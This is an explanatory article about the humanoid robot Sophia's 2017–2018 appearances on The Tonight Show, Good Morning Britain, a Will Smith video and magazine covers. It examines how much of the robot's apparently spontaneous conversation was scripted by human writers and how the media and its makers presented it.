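# Sophia the robot on talk shows and magazine covers, 2017–2018

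## The robot, its software and the people behind its appearances

Sophia is a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. It has a face of soft synthetic skin, a transparent skull and a female voice. At its launch in 2016, it was little more than a head and torso. During 2017 and 2018 it appeared on television talk shows, in fashion magazines, at the United Nations and at business conferences on several continents. Hanson Robotics presented it both as a platform for artificial intelligence (AI) research and as a fictional character with a personality and a life story. Audiences could not easily tell which they were watching, and the company and its critics disagreed about how much that mattered.

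### Hanson Robotics and the 2016 debut

David Hanson, the company's founder, studied animation, film and media at the Rhode Island School of Design, and in the late 1990s he sculpted, painted and worked on animatronic figures for Disney's theme parks (Snow, 2018, *A Completely Simulated Organism*). In 2007 he received a doctorate in aesthetic studies from the University of Texas at Dallas. By then he was making robot portraits, including heads of Albert Einstein and the novelist Philip K. Dick. He moved the company to Hong Kong in 2014 after winning a city-sponsored competition. The prize helped him hire Ben Goertzel as chief scientist, whose field is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

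Thomas Riccio, a theatre director who taught Hanson in Dallas and wrote dialogue for the early robots, gives the fullest account of how people prepared Sophia for the public. His *Sophia Robot* (2021) combines memoir with company scripts and what colleagues told him. He worked for Hanson on and off from 2005 to 2010, and in March 2016 he photographed the robot with Hanson in New York during a break in a *60 Minutes* interview. He rejoined only in early 2018, as creative director, and left about a year later, so his account of 2017 is partly second-hand. He is sympathetic to the robot and defends it as a work of art, which gives some weight to his admissions about how much of its talk people wrote.

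Hanson's team first switched Sophia on in February 2016 and showed it publicly a month later at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. The business channel CNBC filmed Hanson there asking the robot whether it wanted to destroy humans, and adding "please say 'no.'" The robot said it would. Accounts differ on the exact wording. Inverse's *This Humanoid Robot Used SXSW to Gather Data on Humans* has "OK, I will destroy humans", while Riccio has a slightly longer sentence followed by a smile. The clip drew millions of views. Mic's *Startlingly Creepy and Lifelike Robot Named Sophia Wants to “Destroy All Humans”* treated the answer as a sign of the machine's intelligence.

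Riccio has a more ordinary explanation for the line, which he attributes to Audrey Brown, the robot's main character writer at the time. He says she wrote it and others like it, such as a joke about dominating the human race, to attract the media. For these lines he cites a selection from the robot's chatbot, dated 2017, which suggests that the reply was stored in the chatbot rather than scripted for the CNBC filming. This is an inference, and it is not known which software was running during the filming.

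### Three control systems

Goertzel publicly described the robot's software at least twice in this period, to the news site Quartz in November 2017 and on his own website in June 2018. Both times he divided it into three parts, which require different amounts of human work.

The *timeline editor* plays a pre-written sequence of speech, expressions and gestures. According to Goertzel, the company used it for prepared speeches and occasionally for media interviews with questions known beforehand. He told Quartz that the robot could use machine learning to fit pauses and facial expressions to a text that people had written and loaded.

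The *templated chatbot* matches speech to keywords and picks a reply from a store written mostly by people, who do not know which line it will pick next. Goertzel said this system had "a limited level of understanding" and sometimes took an answer from an online source or generated one by a partly random process. He told Quartz that its closest popular equivalent was Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

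OpenCog is a research software framework meant to lead to AGI. Goertzel could point to a few demonstrations from 2016. In one, Sophia conversed at an AGI conference using statistical models trained on Dick's novels. In another, a sibling robot called Han made elementary logical deductions, which Goertzel called trivial. Sophia's ordinary public appearances made little use of OpenCog up to mid-2018. In an interview published in March 2018, Hanson told Snow that the company was running it in laboratory experiments. In June, Goertzel wrote that it had become stable enough to control the robot in real time only in the previous few months.

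An earlier paper, *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017), gives OpenCog a larger role. It reports a pilot study from September 2017 in which Sophia led ten people through meditation exercises, and it names OpenCog as one source of the robot's "underlying intelligence", alongside ChatScript, a tool for writing chatbot dialogue. But in June 2018 Goertzel wrote that the pilot had run on a "relatively simple" chatbot-type script, and that only the next round of studies used OpenCog as the control system. The later description is probably more accurate, since Goertzel had spent years on OpenCog and had no obvious motive to play it down.

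In the same June 2018 post he said that most of Sophia's public appearances had used the timeline editor or the chatbot, but not how many had used each. He said that he and Hanson tended to dislike scripts and preferred to meet the robot in public "in a mode where we can't predict what she's going to say next". The company also ran the robot in *hybrid mode*, using both a script and the chatbot within one appearance. A viewer who saw one spontaneous exchange could not infer that the rest of the segment was spontaneous.

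### From a spoken question to a reply

Brown explained to Riccio in October 2018 how the chatbot works, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (Hanson, Imran and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same process for a later model. For example, someone in front of the robot might say, "Tell me a joke."

The robot records the sound and sends the audio file over the internet to Google's speech recognition service, which returns a line of text in lower case without punctuation. The dialogue software then searches its store for an entry with matching keywords. Riccio prints such an entry from Bina48, a robot that Hanson modelled on a living woman, Bina Rothblatt, and whose dialogue Riccio helped to write. The prompt "tell me a joke" leads to a joke about a toaster that knows more quantum physics than the professors at MIT. The writer inserted tags, short pieces of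 code, by hand around the words to make the robot yawn before and after the punchline. Sophia inherited this method and, in reworked form, much of the earlier robots' dialogue and many of their gestures.

When several replies fit, the software may choose between a recently used one and a fresh one, for variety. A factual question that the stored replies don't cover, such as who is president of Argentina, can trigger a web search. This may explain why, as Inverse noted, reporters at the 2016 festival found some of the robot's answers thoughtful and others more like the opening of a Wikipedia entry.

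The chosen text goes to a speech synthesiser, and animation software moves the mouth in time with the sound. More than thirty small motors, many of them attached to the inside of the face, pull the skin into shape. Hanson and colleagues write that by 2020 the system also picked gestures from a library according to keywords in the sentence and added random variation to the movement. It is unclear how much of this existed in 2017.

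All this takes time, and a motionless face would make the delay obvious. While the software waits, the robot runs filler movements of the head, face, arms and hands. When the internet connection is slow, the audience sees a furrowed brow and pursed lips, which look like thought.

According to Brown, turning speech into text was the step that failed most often. The speech service worked best with American English, and even British speakers sometimes put on American accents to get better answers. Questions with three or four clauses and some backtracking almost never worked. When the software found no match, the robot fell back on a default line. Riccio had written such lines for years and suited each to its character, which made a software fault seem like a trait of the person portrayed. His Einstein robot would apologise and explain that it had been "thinking how black holes bend time and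 space".

Sophia's writers gave the robot a backstory of eager innocence. It was "still learning" and "only a few years old", which made listeners ready to forgive a clumsy answer as they would a child's. Riccio says that such stumbles, if they were not too bad, won the robot sympathy and made it seem more human. This is an observation from his work, not a measured result, but the meditation pilot offers an example. During one session the robot stopped speaking for eight minutes, which was not planned. Its eyes were closed because engineers had just programmed it to mirror the participant's blinking, and he had shut his own. Afterwards he described a transcendent experience. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that the session might have affected him less "if Sophia had not 'malfunctioned.'"

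The backstory also made it harder to recognize wrong or vague replies as evidence of the program's limits, as an observer normally would. When the audience took such a reply for the awkwardness of a young mind, it could strengthen their impression that Sophia had a mind.

### Writers, operators and rehearsals

Until early 2018, Brown, a former DJ and a friend of Hanson's wife, did most of the writing. Hanson and Jeanne Lim, then the company's chief marketing officer and later its chief executive, also worked on the character. As invitations increased, the company added several women to the team, some of them freelancers, as well as a Stanford doctoral student and Riccio himself. Most had never written a character or dialogue. Riccio did not think this was a great handicap, because so much of the material was fragmentary or followed patterns from earlier robots.

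For corporate events, one or two writers worked out the text with the sponsor, and Lim gave final approval. Hanson wrote or co-wrote the scripts for the more important AI events. According to Riccio, the team had to build a thoughtful, compassionate character and also produce enough event material "to keep the cash flowing", and these two jobs often conflicted.

Under that pressure, the writers reused material. A news report on Hanson Robotics' website describes the robot greeting its hosts at the 2016 Web Summit in Lisbon, introducing itself as "the latest robot from Hanson Robotics" and saying it was so happy to be there. Riccio prints a script for a 2017 banking seminar that opens with almost the same words, with the name of the event changed. The script also contains the human presenter's lines, including compliments and a laugh. When both sides of an exchange were scripted, the robot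 could deliver its next line at the right moment without understanding the question.

Riccio directed a rehearsal between the robot and Rosanne Somerson, president of the Rhode Island School of Design, for a 2018 commencement ceremony. He describes the robot's 2017 conversation with Arnold Schwarzenegger at a conference in Ukraine as also scripted and rehearsed. Snow noted that much of the robot's speech at the 2018 CES technology fair was "pre-coded". Goertzel said that questions for press interviews were occasionally agreed in advance, so that the answers could be stored in the timeline editor. He did not name the interviews.

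The staff also had physical reasons to plan ahead. The robot's motors and computers generated a great deal of heat, and in a wig or heavy clothing it could run only for short periods before it risked shutting down. A script let the staff plan around battery life and temperature as well as prepare jokes.

Hanson Robotics says in its undated online *FAQs* that two employees normally travel with Sophia: a robot manager and an *operator*, who sets the robot up and runs it during an appearance. The role existed by September 2017, when Goertzel and colleagues mentioned a software developer who served as robot operator for the meditation pilot. The team sat in the corridor, followed a live transcript on a laptop, and could prompt the robot to go on. Monroe did so after the eight silent minutes. Guzman (2019) wrote in *Viral Robot Sophia Says She's a 'Fan' of Dating Apps* that Sophia was tethered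 to a human operator during an interview with a journalist that year. An operator was therefore probably also near the robot in television studios, but these sources do not establish what the operator did there or whether anyone steered a particular reply.

Riccio gives Sophia's fees as $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance, each lasting one to three days, and $200,000 to $350,000 per commercial. He got these figures from Hanson in an online meeting on 7 March 2018. One Sophia cost at least $200,000 to build. The fees are general ranges, and Riccio does not connect them with any talk show, magazine or video, so they are not evidence that any particular programme paid.

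### How much of it was scripted?

On the same day in March 2018, Riccio also spoke with Lim, whom he cites as saying that 90% of Sophia's events followed a script at first, the most specific estimate available. He adds that as the software improved, the robot moved into hybrid mode and could also hold whole conversations using only the chatbot. In its FAQ, however, Hanson Robotics acknowledges that prepared speeches mix scripted dialogue with AI under a technician's supervision, but maintains that "most of the time" the robot engages people in autonomous conversation.

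Part of the conflict may come from counting different things. Lim's figure refers to events, while the company's phrase refers to the robot's dealings with people in general, which could include chats in the laboratory or with visitors after a speech. The word "autonomous" is also broad enough to cover a chatbot that selects Brown's sentences without help.

The company's answer also seems to date from after 2018, because it mentions 24 builds of Sophia and an improved second set of walking legs. It may therefore describe a newer system and be of little use as evidence about the talk shows of 2017.

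The FAQ is a weak source even for its own period, because it addresses potential customers and some of its claims do not fit the technical record. In it, the company claims that Sophia chooses suitable facial expressions "without being programmed", but Riccio shows writers tagging expressions into the dialogue by hand, and Hanson and colleagues describe a gesture library that works by keyword. Hanson Robotics is franker on another page, *Sophia*, where it acknowledges, in the robot's voice, that in hybrid mode a team of writers scripts some of the interactions and people help to navigate them.

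Lim's estimate is a round number, given from memory, that reached print through Riccio three years later. Neither of them says when "initially" ended or how much improvisation a scripted event could contain. But Lim approved the event scripts, so she was in a position to know, and an executive selling an intelligent robot had little to gain by overstating how many of its events were scripted. Goertzel's statement about the timeline editor and the chatbot is compatible with her figure but does not confirm it. When nothing else is known about a 2017 appearance, a script is the better first guess. It remains a guess based on company practice until someone who prepared or watched the segment supplies the details.

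## Television in 2017: The Tonight Show and Good Morning Britain

Sophia appeared on *The Tonight Show*, NBC's late-night talk show in New York, on 25 April 2017, and on *Good Morning Britain*, ITV's weekday breakfast programme, on 21 June. Hanson accompanied the robot both times, and it was asked for a joke on each programme. Nobody who prepared either segment seems to have published a full account, but reporters quoted much of the dialogue, and some of the lines give clues to the preparation.

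### The Tonight Show

The April segment was the first in a recurring feature, "Tonight Showbotics", in which the host, Jimmy Fallon, tried out new robots. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2017), which also had a robot in that segment, published the running order the next day. Sophia returned to the programme in November 2018.

Howie Choset, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon, came on first with a snake-like machine that crawled up Fallon's leg. When it reached his knee, Fallon told it, "Slow down there, mister!" A camera in its head showed the audience his face from below. Choset explained that such robots could search rubble and inspect nuclear plants. He offered to have this one squeeze harder, but Fallon declined. Sophia appeared next. To close the segment, Fallon launched a lightweight flying butterfly built by the German company Festo over the audience, and three more joined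 it.

Quartz quotes the start of Sophia's part, in which Fallon told Hanson that the "friend" he had brought was "really freaking me out". Hanson explained that Sophia was a social robot that used AI to see people, understand conversation and form relationships. He then turned the robot towards Fallon for a short conversation. It said that *The Tonight Show* was its favourite show and told a joke about cheese. "I'm getting laughs," it said, and suggested that perhaps it should host the programme instead. It then challenged Fallon to "robot rock, paper, scissors" and won, calling the victory a good beginning to its plan to dominate the human race.

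The robot could have delivered these lines without following what was happening, although several sound like reactions to the moment. A writer can put any programme's name into a compliment, as Hanson's team did with conference names. "I'm getting laughs" is a safe line after a joke in front of a studio audience, and it works as irony if there is little laughter. According to Quartz, the robot was "handed the lines" on the show, although it might have determined when to say them.

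Quartz says that Sophia was "likely" running the templated chatbot for the Fallon interview. "Likely" is the reporter's word, and Goertzel, who described the chatbot to Quartz, is not quoted as confirming it. A keyword system can easily handle a question such as whether the robot knows any jokes, but the staff could just as easily have anticipated the question and put the answer in the timeline editor. The quoted dialogue is consistent with either method, and also with hybrid mode.

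Riccio cites the line about domination from the robot's chatbot and names Brown as its author. That doesn't establish which control system delivered it, since the staff could have copied a stored chatbot reply into a script. "A good beginning" makes sense only if the robot has just won, so a person or a program had to know the result of the game or fix it in advance.

### How Sophia could have won the game

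Neither NBC nor Hanson Robotics appears to have explained how the robot played. There are at least three possibilities: a camera recognised Fallon's hand, the robot made a fixed move, or an operator intervened.

The best evidence that Sophia used a camera to recognise Fallon's move comes from a talk Hanson gave in Singapore on 3 May, eight days after the broadcast. *Soulful Robots*, a report of the event by the government technology agency GovTech Singapore, describes Sophia as able to detect hand gestures "well enough to play rock-paper-scissors with you". Software with that ability could have identified Fallon's move, compared it with the robot's own and selected a line for a win, a loss or a draw. But the report summarises a promotional talk, gives no success rate and does not mention the game with Fallon. It therefore makes camera recognition plausible but does not show that the robot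 used it on the programme.

A fixed move would have been much simpler, because it avoids the difficult part, recognising the opponent's hand. Hanson Robotics says on an undated page about the robot's gestures that an animation team works out new hand movements on a virtual model of Sophia. If the company already worked this way in early 2017, it could have prepared a fist, a flat hand or two extended fingers in advance. But against an opponent who chooses at random, a fixed move wins only one time in three, or half the time if every draw is replayed. To rely on the victory line, the staff would have needed Fallon's cooperation, or another line ready in case he won.

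An operator could have solved this problem by watching the two hands and choosing the robot's next line, or even its move. Staff had some control of this kind in the meditation pilot that Goertzel and colleagues ran that September, but no source reports that an operator controlled the robot during the game with Fallon.

Another robot in the same segment, however, had a documented operator. Matt Travers, a systems scientist at Carnegie Mellon, controlled the snake robot from off stage, as the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute reported. Fallon still spoke to the robot as if it had decided to climb his leg. The programme's playful treatment of a remotely controlled robot makes a hidden operator for Sophia easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that there was one.

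### "Basically alive"

Hanson made the most disputed remark of the evening before the robot had said anything to Fallon. After Hanson described what Sophia could do, Fallon asked in a half whisper, "So she's basically alive; is that what you're saying?" Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive."

The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) says that Hanson made this remark to Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a rival late-night show. Quartz is more likely to be right, because it reproduces both sides of the exchange and continues through the joke and the suggestion that Sophia should host, while The Verge quotes only two words. The simplest explanation is that The Verge confused Kimmel with Jimmy Fallon, the host of The Tonight Show.

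The full exchange also shows that Fallon introduced the phrase and Hanson accepted and repeated it. Viewers could have taken Hanson's answer as banter, but he had just told them, apparently in earnest, that the robot understood conversation, and he made this plainly false claim in the same assured tone. Goertzel described the chatbot more modestly, telling Quartz that Sophia pieced phrases together to suit the context but "doesn't understand everything she's saying".

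The Verge called the remark "grossly misleading" and asked Goertzel how he reconciled it with wanting the public to understand the robot properly. He replied that Hanson "always speaks from his heart" and did not always phrase things as Goertzel would. He said Hanson was a sculptor who had set out to make his sculptures come alive and believed he was doing so. Goertzel did not think Hanson ever said anything purely for publicity. This may be a fair account of Hanson's motives, but talk show viewers had no way of knowing that he meant "alive" in a sculptor's sense.

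### Good Morning Britain

Piers Morgan and Susanna Reid interviewed Sophia and Hanson on *Good Morning Britain*. The celebrity news site Entertainment Daily published the longest series of questions and answers from the interview. When Reid asked the robot whether it knew which programme it was on, it named the show correctly and said that few in Britain were hotter, "and I don't mean the weather". It then praised the country's architecture, art, technology and people. Morgan said, "You're a little freak, aren't you?" When he asked what was best about the UK compared with America, the robot complimented his "posh English accent".

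According to Robitzski in *Piers Morgan Sexually Harassed a Robot on Live TV*, Reid then began, "I didn't come up with this question, but I have to ask now." Morgan interrupted to finish it for her: "Are you single?" The robot replied that it was "technically just a little more than a year old" and a bit young to worry about romance. It described its ideal partner as wise, compassionate and a "super-genius". Morgan also asked how it would handle a very confident man who liked the sound of his own voice. It said it would ask him to concentrate more on observing and listening than on talking. Morgan posted a clip of that answer on Twitter.

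Hanson took the idea of relationships with robots more seriously. He told the presenters that his company was building "relationship machines that can understand us and then ultimately care about us". Morgan asked whether he might have a wife like Sophia in 20 years. Hanson said that AI was "going through a childhood", which he wanted to respect. ITV's *Meet Sophia, the eerily human-like robot* has him adding that robots might someday "reach an age of consent but not yet". Entertainment Daily has him saying only that they might someday "be capable".

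Hanson and the robot gave consistent answers. The reply about being one year old fit the childlike backstory that the writers had given Sophia, and it was also literally accurate, since the robot was then 16 months old. But talk of a childhood implied that the robot would mature as a child does, and nothing about its software in 2017 justified that expectation. Any improvement would come from engineers and writers changing the system.

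### Who knew the questions?

Reid's aside is the only comment from either programme that bears directly on preparation. The A.V. Club's *Piers Morgan explores the future of creepiness by hitting on a robot*, which misidentifies Reid as Laura Tobin, took it to mean that someone had given the presenters at least some of the questions. That is a reasonable reading, especially as Morgan could complete the question before Reid had asked it. But the aside does not reveal who wrote the question. It could have come from a list sent by Hanson Robotics, from one of the programme's own producers, or from Morgan himself before they went on air.

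A question written in advance does not prove that the robot's staff had seen it. They hardly needed to see it, because they could easily predict that someone would ask a female-looking robot whether it was single. Riccio says that Sophia's character was designed to deflect questions about sex. When someone asked whether it had ever been in love, for example, the robot said that it did not "do sexual activities". A reply about being too young could have been in the chatbot for months.

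The opening answers are better evidence of preparation for this particular interview. The joke about the hottest morning news show depends on the programme's name and genre. The chatbot could look up facts online, but a pun on the weather is much more likely to have come from a writer who knew where the robot was going. This writer may have prepared only a few lines for the visit, while the chatbot produced the other answers.

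The robot's answer to Morgan's question about the confident man is harder to explain, because it closely fits what sounds like a joke he made up about himself. A stored reply about listening might have matched a word such as "voice", but the speech service had trouble with British accents and long sentences. If the staff knew the question beforehand, an operator could have avoided this problem by starting the right answer at the right time. The number of apt replies that two British presenters received also suggests this kind of preparation, but only weakly, because reporters tend to quote the exchanges that worked.

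Two of the news reports state that people had programmed the replies. Entertainment Daily writes that Sophia "had been pre programmed with certain answers to their questions", and Robitzski attributes the responses to "some engineer in the back room". Neither names a source. Both claims fit the company's usual practice, though Robitzski is probably wrong to credit an engineer, since writers such as Brown produced most of the robot's lines. Some preparation for *Good Morning Britain* is very likely, but how much of the interview it covered is unknown.

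### What viewers and readers were told

The first notices of the Tonight Show segment were brief. NBC New York's *‘Tonight': Fallon Plays ‘Rock, Paper, Scissors' With Sophia the Robot* (2017) is a one-sentence caption from one of the network's local stations. Page's *Jimmy Fallon Meets Snakebot, Sophia, and the eMotion Butterflies Robots* (2017) names the robots and the feature but adds little else. The table compares these notices with the longer accounts.

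| Programme | Account | How it described Sophia | Mention of writers, scripts or programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tonight Show | NBC New York | "very human-like"; plays rock-paper-scissors | None |
| The Tonight Show | Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute | "human-like"; tells a joke and challenges Fallon | None for Sophia, but names the snake robot's operator |
| The Tonight Show | Page | "lifelike" | None |
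| The Tonight Show | Quartz, in November | Robotics combined with chatbot software | Says the robot was "handed the lines" |
| Good Morning Britain | ITV | Uses AI to communicate and facial expressions to convey emotions | None |
| Good Morning Britain | Entertainment Daily | Talks, smiles and tells jokes "through artificial intelligence" | Says certain answers were programmed beforehand |
| Good Morning Britain | Robitzski | Not yet capable of a full conversation | Says an engineer programmed the responses |
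| Good Morning Britain | The A.V. Club | Can chat "awkwardly" on various topics | Says the presenters received some questions; credits programmers with the robot's rebuff |

Neither NBC nor ITV mentioned human authorship in its text. Lack of space is enough to explain the omission from NBC's caption. ITV had room to quote Hanson at some length and to say that the robot communicated "using artificial intelligence", which could mean anything from speech recognition to understanding. It then invited readers to watch the presenters "fire Sophia with some questions", which suggested that the robot was answering on the spot.

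Reporters covering *Good Morning Britain* were quicker to mention programming than those who had covered *The Tonight Show* in April. Morgan's flirtation with Sophia may be one reason. Robitzski's joke depends on the idea that if somebody else had supplied the robot's replies, Morgan was flirting with that person's work. Entertainment Daily gave programmed answers a single sentence, which fits poorly with its claim that Sophia shocked the hosts by "being able to answer their questions". It also reprinted viewers' tweets calling the robot "creepy" and "extremely clever". A few tweets chosen by an entertainment site cannot represent the audience, but they show that some viewers credited the robot with the cleverness of its lines.

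A broadcaster could easily have described Sophia more clearly. In the BBC's undated article *How it feels to meet Sophia, a machine with a human face*, the presenter Michael Mosley asked the robot prepared questions about the jokes it knew and the best and worst traits of humanity. The article stated that Sophia was "not using artificial intelligence" in this interview and that its answers were scripted.

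## Magazine covers, the Will Smith video and the return to The Tonight Show

The BBC told its readers that Sophia's answers were scripted, but Cosmopolitan India's *The Girl From the Future* (2018), a long interview with the robot, carried no such notice. Magazine readers also didn't see the pauses or misheard questions that a television audience could notice, and editors could choose the photograph in which the robot looked most alive. Sophia appeared on the covers of at least three fashion magazines between December 2016 and March 2018. People who dressed and photographed it in this period described how the robot was handled in more detail than anyone did for the 2017 talk shows.

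### Elle Brasil and Stylist

The *Elle Brasil* cover came first, in December 2016, four months before Sophia appeared on *The Tonight Show*. In early 2018, Eckardt wrote in *How the Label PH5 Transformed Sophia the Robot Into a Fashionista* that the robot got the cover "after abandoning workwear for couture", and called the cover recent, although it was more than a year old. Nobody involved seems to have described the shoot, so it is unknown whether the robot was running.

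The British free weekly *Stylist* put Sophia on the cover of its 400th issue, published on Wednesday 24 January 2018 according to Stylist's *It’s official*. *Stylist magazine celebrates 400th edition with ‘robot takeover’* (Kakar, 2018) gives the magazine's circulation as just under 500,000. Drones photographed the issue's fashion pages, a machine applied make-up and a robot created a font. InPublishing's *Stylist celebrates 400th issue* describes Sophia modelling the season's dresses over eight pages and repeats the publishers' promise of "a frank interview about the meaning of life".

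The robot had blonde hair in the photographs. International Business Times wrote in *Robot or model?* that it was "hard to tell if this was a machine or a real ...", which is easier to believe of a still picture than of the robot in motion. In the interview, the robot told the editor-in-chief that the meaning of life was "to maximise pattern existence". It named Hanson as its greatest love and asked the editor not to tell him.

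Stylist also joked that the robot had flown in the day before the shoot and asked only for good wifi, though it did need a connection to hold a conversation.

In the same issue, Stylist used Botnik, software that imitates the writing people feed it, to help write the editor's letter. The magazine called Botnik a "human-robot hybrid". The letter included the claim that "sunglasses are still taboo in the night". The answers quoted from Sophia's interview are much more coherent. How the magazine conducted that interview is unknown, but the contrast suggests that people wrote the replies or edited them heavily.

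The magazine kept up the fiction that Sophia was an author. In October 2019, Stylist (2019) asked ten former cover stars what the past decade had taught them, and printed an essay under the robot's name alongside those by the food writer Nigella Lawson and the boxer Nicola Adams. Stylist named no human writer for the robot's essay, which was fluently written although its narrator called itself "the intellectual equivalent of a human toddler".

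### Dressing and photographing the machine

Eckardt's account comes from Mijia Zhang and Wei Lin, who design the knitwear label PH5 and first met the robot in December 2017. Lin understood that Hanson Robotics wanted to dress Sophia in young designers' clothes instead of white shirts and black blazers to make it seem more human. During the fitting, the robot kept winking, smiling and saying it disliked things, so staff unplugged it while the designers took measurements.

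Sophia's body was difficult to dress. The shoulders were too wide for sleeves, and a loudspeaker in the chest made the bust large. Hanson rejected one dress because its vertical stripes drew attention to the boxy waist. For the CES technology fair in January 2018, the laboratory team turned a PH5 crop top into a dress. Hanson asked whether the robot should wear a wig or a hat there, and the designers persuaded him to leave it bald.

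Being bald also helped keep the robot cool, since heat limits how long it can run in a wig or clothes. Riccio explains that small exhaust fans push hot air out through holes in the transparent skull, which a wig covers. He also describes fashion shoots where wind machines blew the robot's styled hair and dresses, and the crew had to work quickly if it was switched on.

Giulio Di Sturco, an Italian photojournalist, spent ten days with Sophia in Hong Kong on an assignment for the newspaper *La Repubblica* that began in December 2017. The newspaper used one of his portraits on a magazine cover. In Canon's *Giulio Di Sturco on photographing Sophia the humanoid robot*, he describes two ways to photograph it. The photographer can give the robot the expression he wants, switch it off and spend time "making everything perfect", as with a still life, or leave it on and see how it reacts to the camera.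 Switching it off also stops the motors from generating heat.

Di Sturco left the robot on. It hardly responded at first, but on the last day it gave a slight smile, and he felt it had realised it had to pose. He told Canon he thought it had learnt this by researching on the web. He was less sure when he spoke to Greshko for *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human* (2018), and wondered whether an engineer had "put something in the software".

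The engineer is the more likely explanation. The chatbot could look up a fact online, but no published account of the software describes it studying pictures of models and copying them. The change may also have been unrelated to posing. Riccio writes that when the robot's cameras detected a familiar face, it ran stored movements such as widening its eyes and tilting its head. A photographer's camera hides much of his face, and Di Sturco was working in a small, dark room with lights he had never used. Better light or a clearer view of him might have triggered a stored expression.

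Still photographs also made the body seem more capable than it was. The BBC's *CES 2018* (2018) describes the head as "really the extent of the robotics", mounted on a shell that did not move. A person had to arrange any pose below the neck of such a robot. Twelve Sophias existed when Di Sturco first took an interest in the robot, and most were travelling when he reached Hong Kong. Riccio says their faces and bodies differed slightly. Different magazine covers may therefore have shown different machines.

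### Cosmopolitan India

The March 2018 issue of *Cosmopolitan India* had two covers, one with Sophia and one with the actor Sonam Kapoor. According to The National, the robot wore a dress by the Indian designer Tanieya Khanuja on its cover. In an Instagram video for the magazine, it called itself "the world's most advanced humanoid robot".

Sharma (2018) wrote *Sophia, The World's Most Celebrated Robot, Talks Boyfriends, Fashion and Beauty* for the print issue, and the magazine put it online in May. It opens with the robot's arrival at the studio, "dismantled in a gigantic suitcase, with an engineer in tow". The crew watched the engineer attach the head to the torso and then add the legs. The magazine was open about this work but did not mention a writer.

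The interview that follows is long and polished. Asked about boyfriends, the robot said it was not looking for a man "in the human sense of the word", though a robot with "superior and complementary technology" would be exciting, and added that it was only two years old. On voting, it said that the right to vote would be a milestone, but that it was "technically just two years old" and so under age. The writers had used nearly the same line nine months earlier, when the robot told *Good Morning Britain* that it was "technically just a little more than a year old" and too young for romance.

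Other answers also resemble known scripts. Riccio quotes an exchange from a 2018 business summit in Beijing in which someone asks the robot about taking over the world. It replies that humans and robots have "a symbiotic relationship", each with their own strengths, and that it learns from humans and so reflects them. Riccio states that the company's writing team wrote these answers. In *Cosmopolitan India*, the robot describes "a natural symbiotic relationship", lists the strengths of each side, and tells humans that it learns from their actions. The resemblance is good evidence that the magazine's replies drew on the same material.

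Sophia's answer about fashion may have included an advertisement. The robot said it wanted something from a label that combined "very edgy designs with traditional knitwear". It didn't name the label, but the description fits PH5, which had started dressing the robot a few months earlier.

*Cosmopolitan India* does not explain how it obtained the answers. Its editor, Nandini Bhalla, told The National that Sophia "arrived at the cover interview in a box", which suggests that some conversation took place on set. The printed text includes the notes "[Smiles]" and "[Laughs]", which could have come from someone watching the robot speak or from a writer, since the Beijing script has similar notes.

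*The National* says that Sophia had not been given the questions before their interview in November 2017, yet made jokes and answered coherently. The newspaper was in a good position to know whether it had sent them. However, it quotes Sophia as saying that its creators considered it "a citizen of the world", and *Cosmopolitan India* printed almost the same phrase four months later, so the robot could have been giving stock answers even to questions it had not received in advance.

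Some of the magazine's questions were long and winding, a kind the speech software rarely understood. In one, the magazine asked what role robots will play in the future, then added "you know, when it comes to coexisting with humans?" At CES that January, Hanson Robotics had asked the BBC's reporter in writing for direct questions and ruled out sex, religion and politics. If the same rules applied in India, the questions about voting and Saudi citizenship probably needed the company's approval. People most likely supplied or selected many of the answers in advance, but no one involved has confirmed it.

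The interview does contain one hint of this. When the magazine asked about a typical day, the robot's reply included "trying new dialogues" and "doing rehearsals".

### "Emote and read emotions"

According to the article's introduction, Sophia can "emote and read emotions". The robot can emote, if that means displaying an expression that a writer has chosen. In the script for the 2017 banking seminar, it says its "default emotion is to be happy" and then looks sad and angry on cue. An actor can do this without feeling anything, and nothing known about the software suggests that the robot felt anything.

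Greshko, citing a publication on Sophia's software, writes that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, let the robot recognise emotions from a person's face and tone of voice and react in kind. This only requires matching a smile or a raised voice to a label such as "happy" or "angry", not understanding why the person feels that way. Greshko adds that with journalists the robot worked through "prewritten trees of responses". It is unknown whether the emotion software was running at the *Cosmopolitan India* shoot, and none of the printed answers depends on it.

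The magazine went further and said Sophia was so much like a real person that "you almost forget" it is a robot, even though the magazine's crew had just watched an engineer attach Sophia's head.

### A date in the Cayman Islands

On Thursday 29 March 2018, Will Smith posted a YouTube video of himself on a "date" with Sophia in the Cayman Islands. Cayman News Service's *Will Smith’s advice on taxes* (2018) reports that Smith closed an investment conference there in February, and that an accountant from KPMG interviewed Sophia at the same event. Their appearances at the conference probably explain the video's location. Cayman Compass' *Alternative Investment Summit* adds that Smith had started his YouTube channel only six weeks before the conference. If he filmed the date during the conference, which ran on 8 and 9 February, he posted the video almost seven weeks later.

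The video opens with compliments. BET quotes Smith telling the robot that he had wanted to meet it "for a really, really long time", and reports that it smiled awkwardly when he handed it a glass of wine. He then told a joke about the kind of music robots like. Hypebeast's *Watch Will Smith Get Friend-Zoned by Sophia the Robot* mentions a delay before the robot reacted.

Smith also brought up his own hip-hop records from the 1980s. According to Fox News, the robot answered, "I've heard your song. Not for me." The robot then brought up *I, Robot*, the 2004 film in which Smith plays a police officer who fights robots. It joked that robots like itself had to watch the film so that they "truly don't get any ideas". According to MediaPost's *Will Smith's Date With Sophia The Robot*, the robot also asked him what he thought of how films portray robots.

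Finally, Smith told the robot that it had "a clear head…literally", a joke about its transparent skull, and leaned in for a kiss. The robot turned him down, saying "I think we can be friends," according to Time. It suggested that they get to know each other for a while. Von Aue writes in *Watch Will Smith's Awkward Date with Sophia the Robot* that the robot then stared blankly, winked and ended with "You're on my friends list now."

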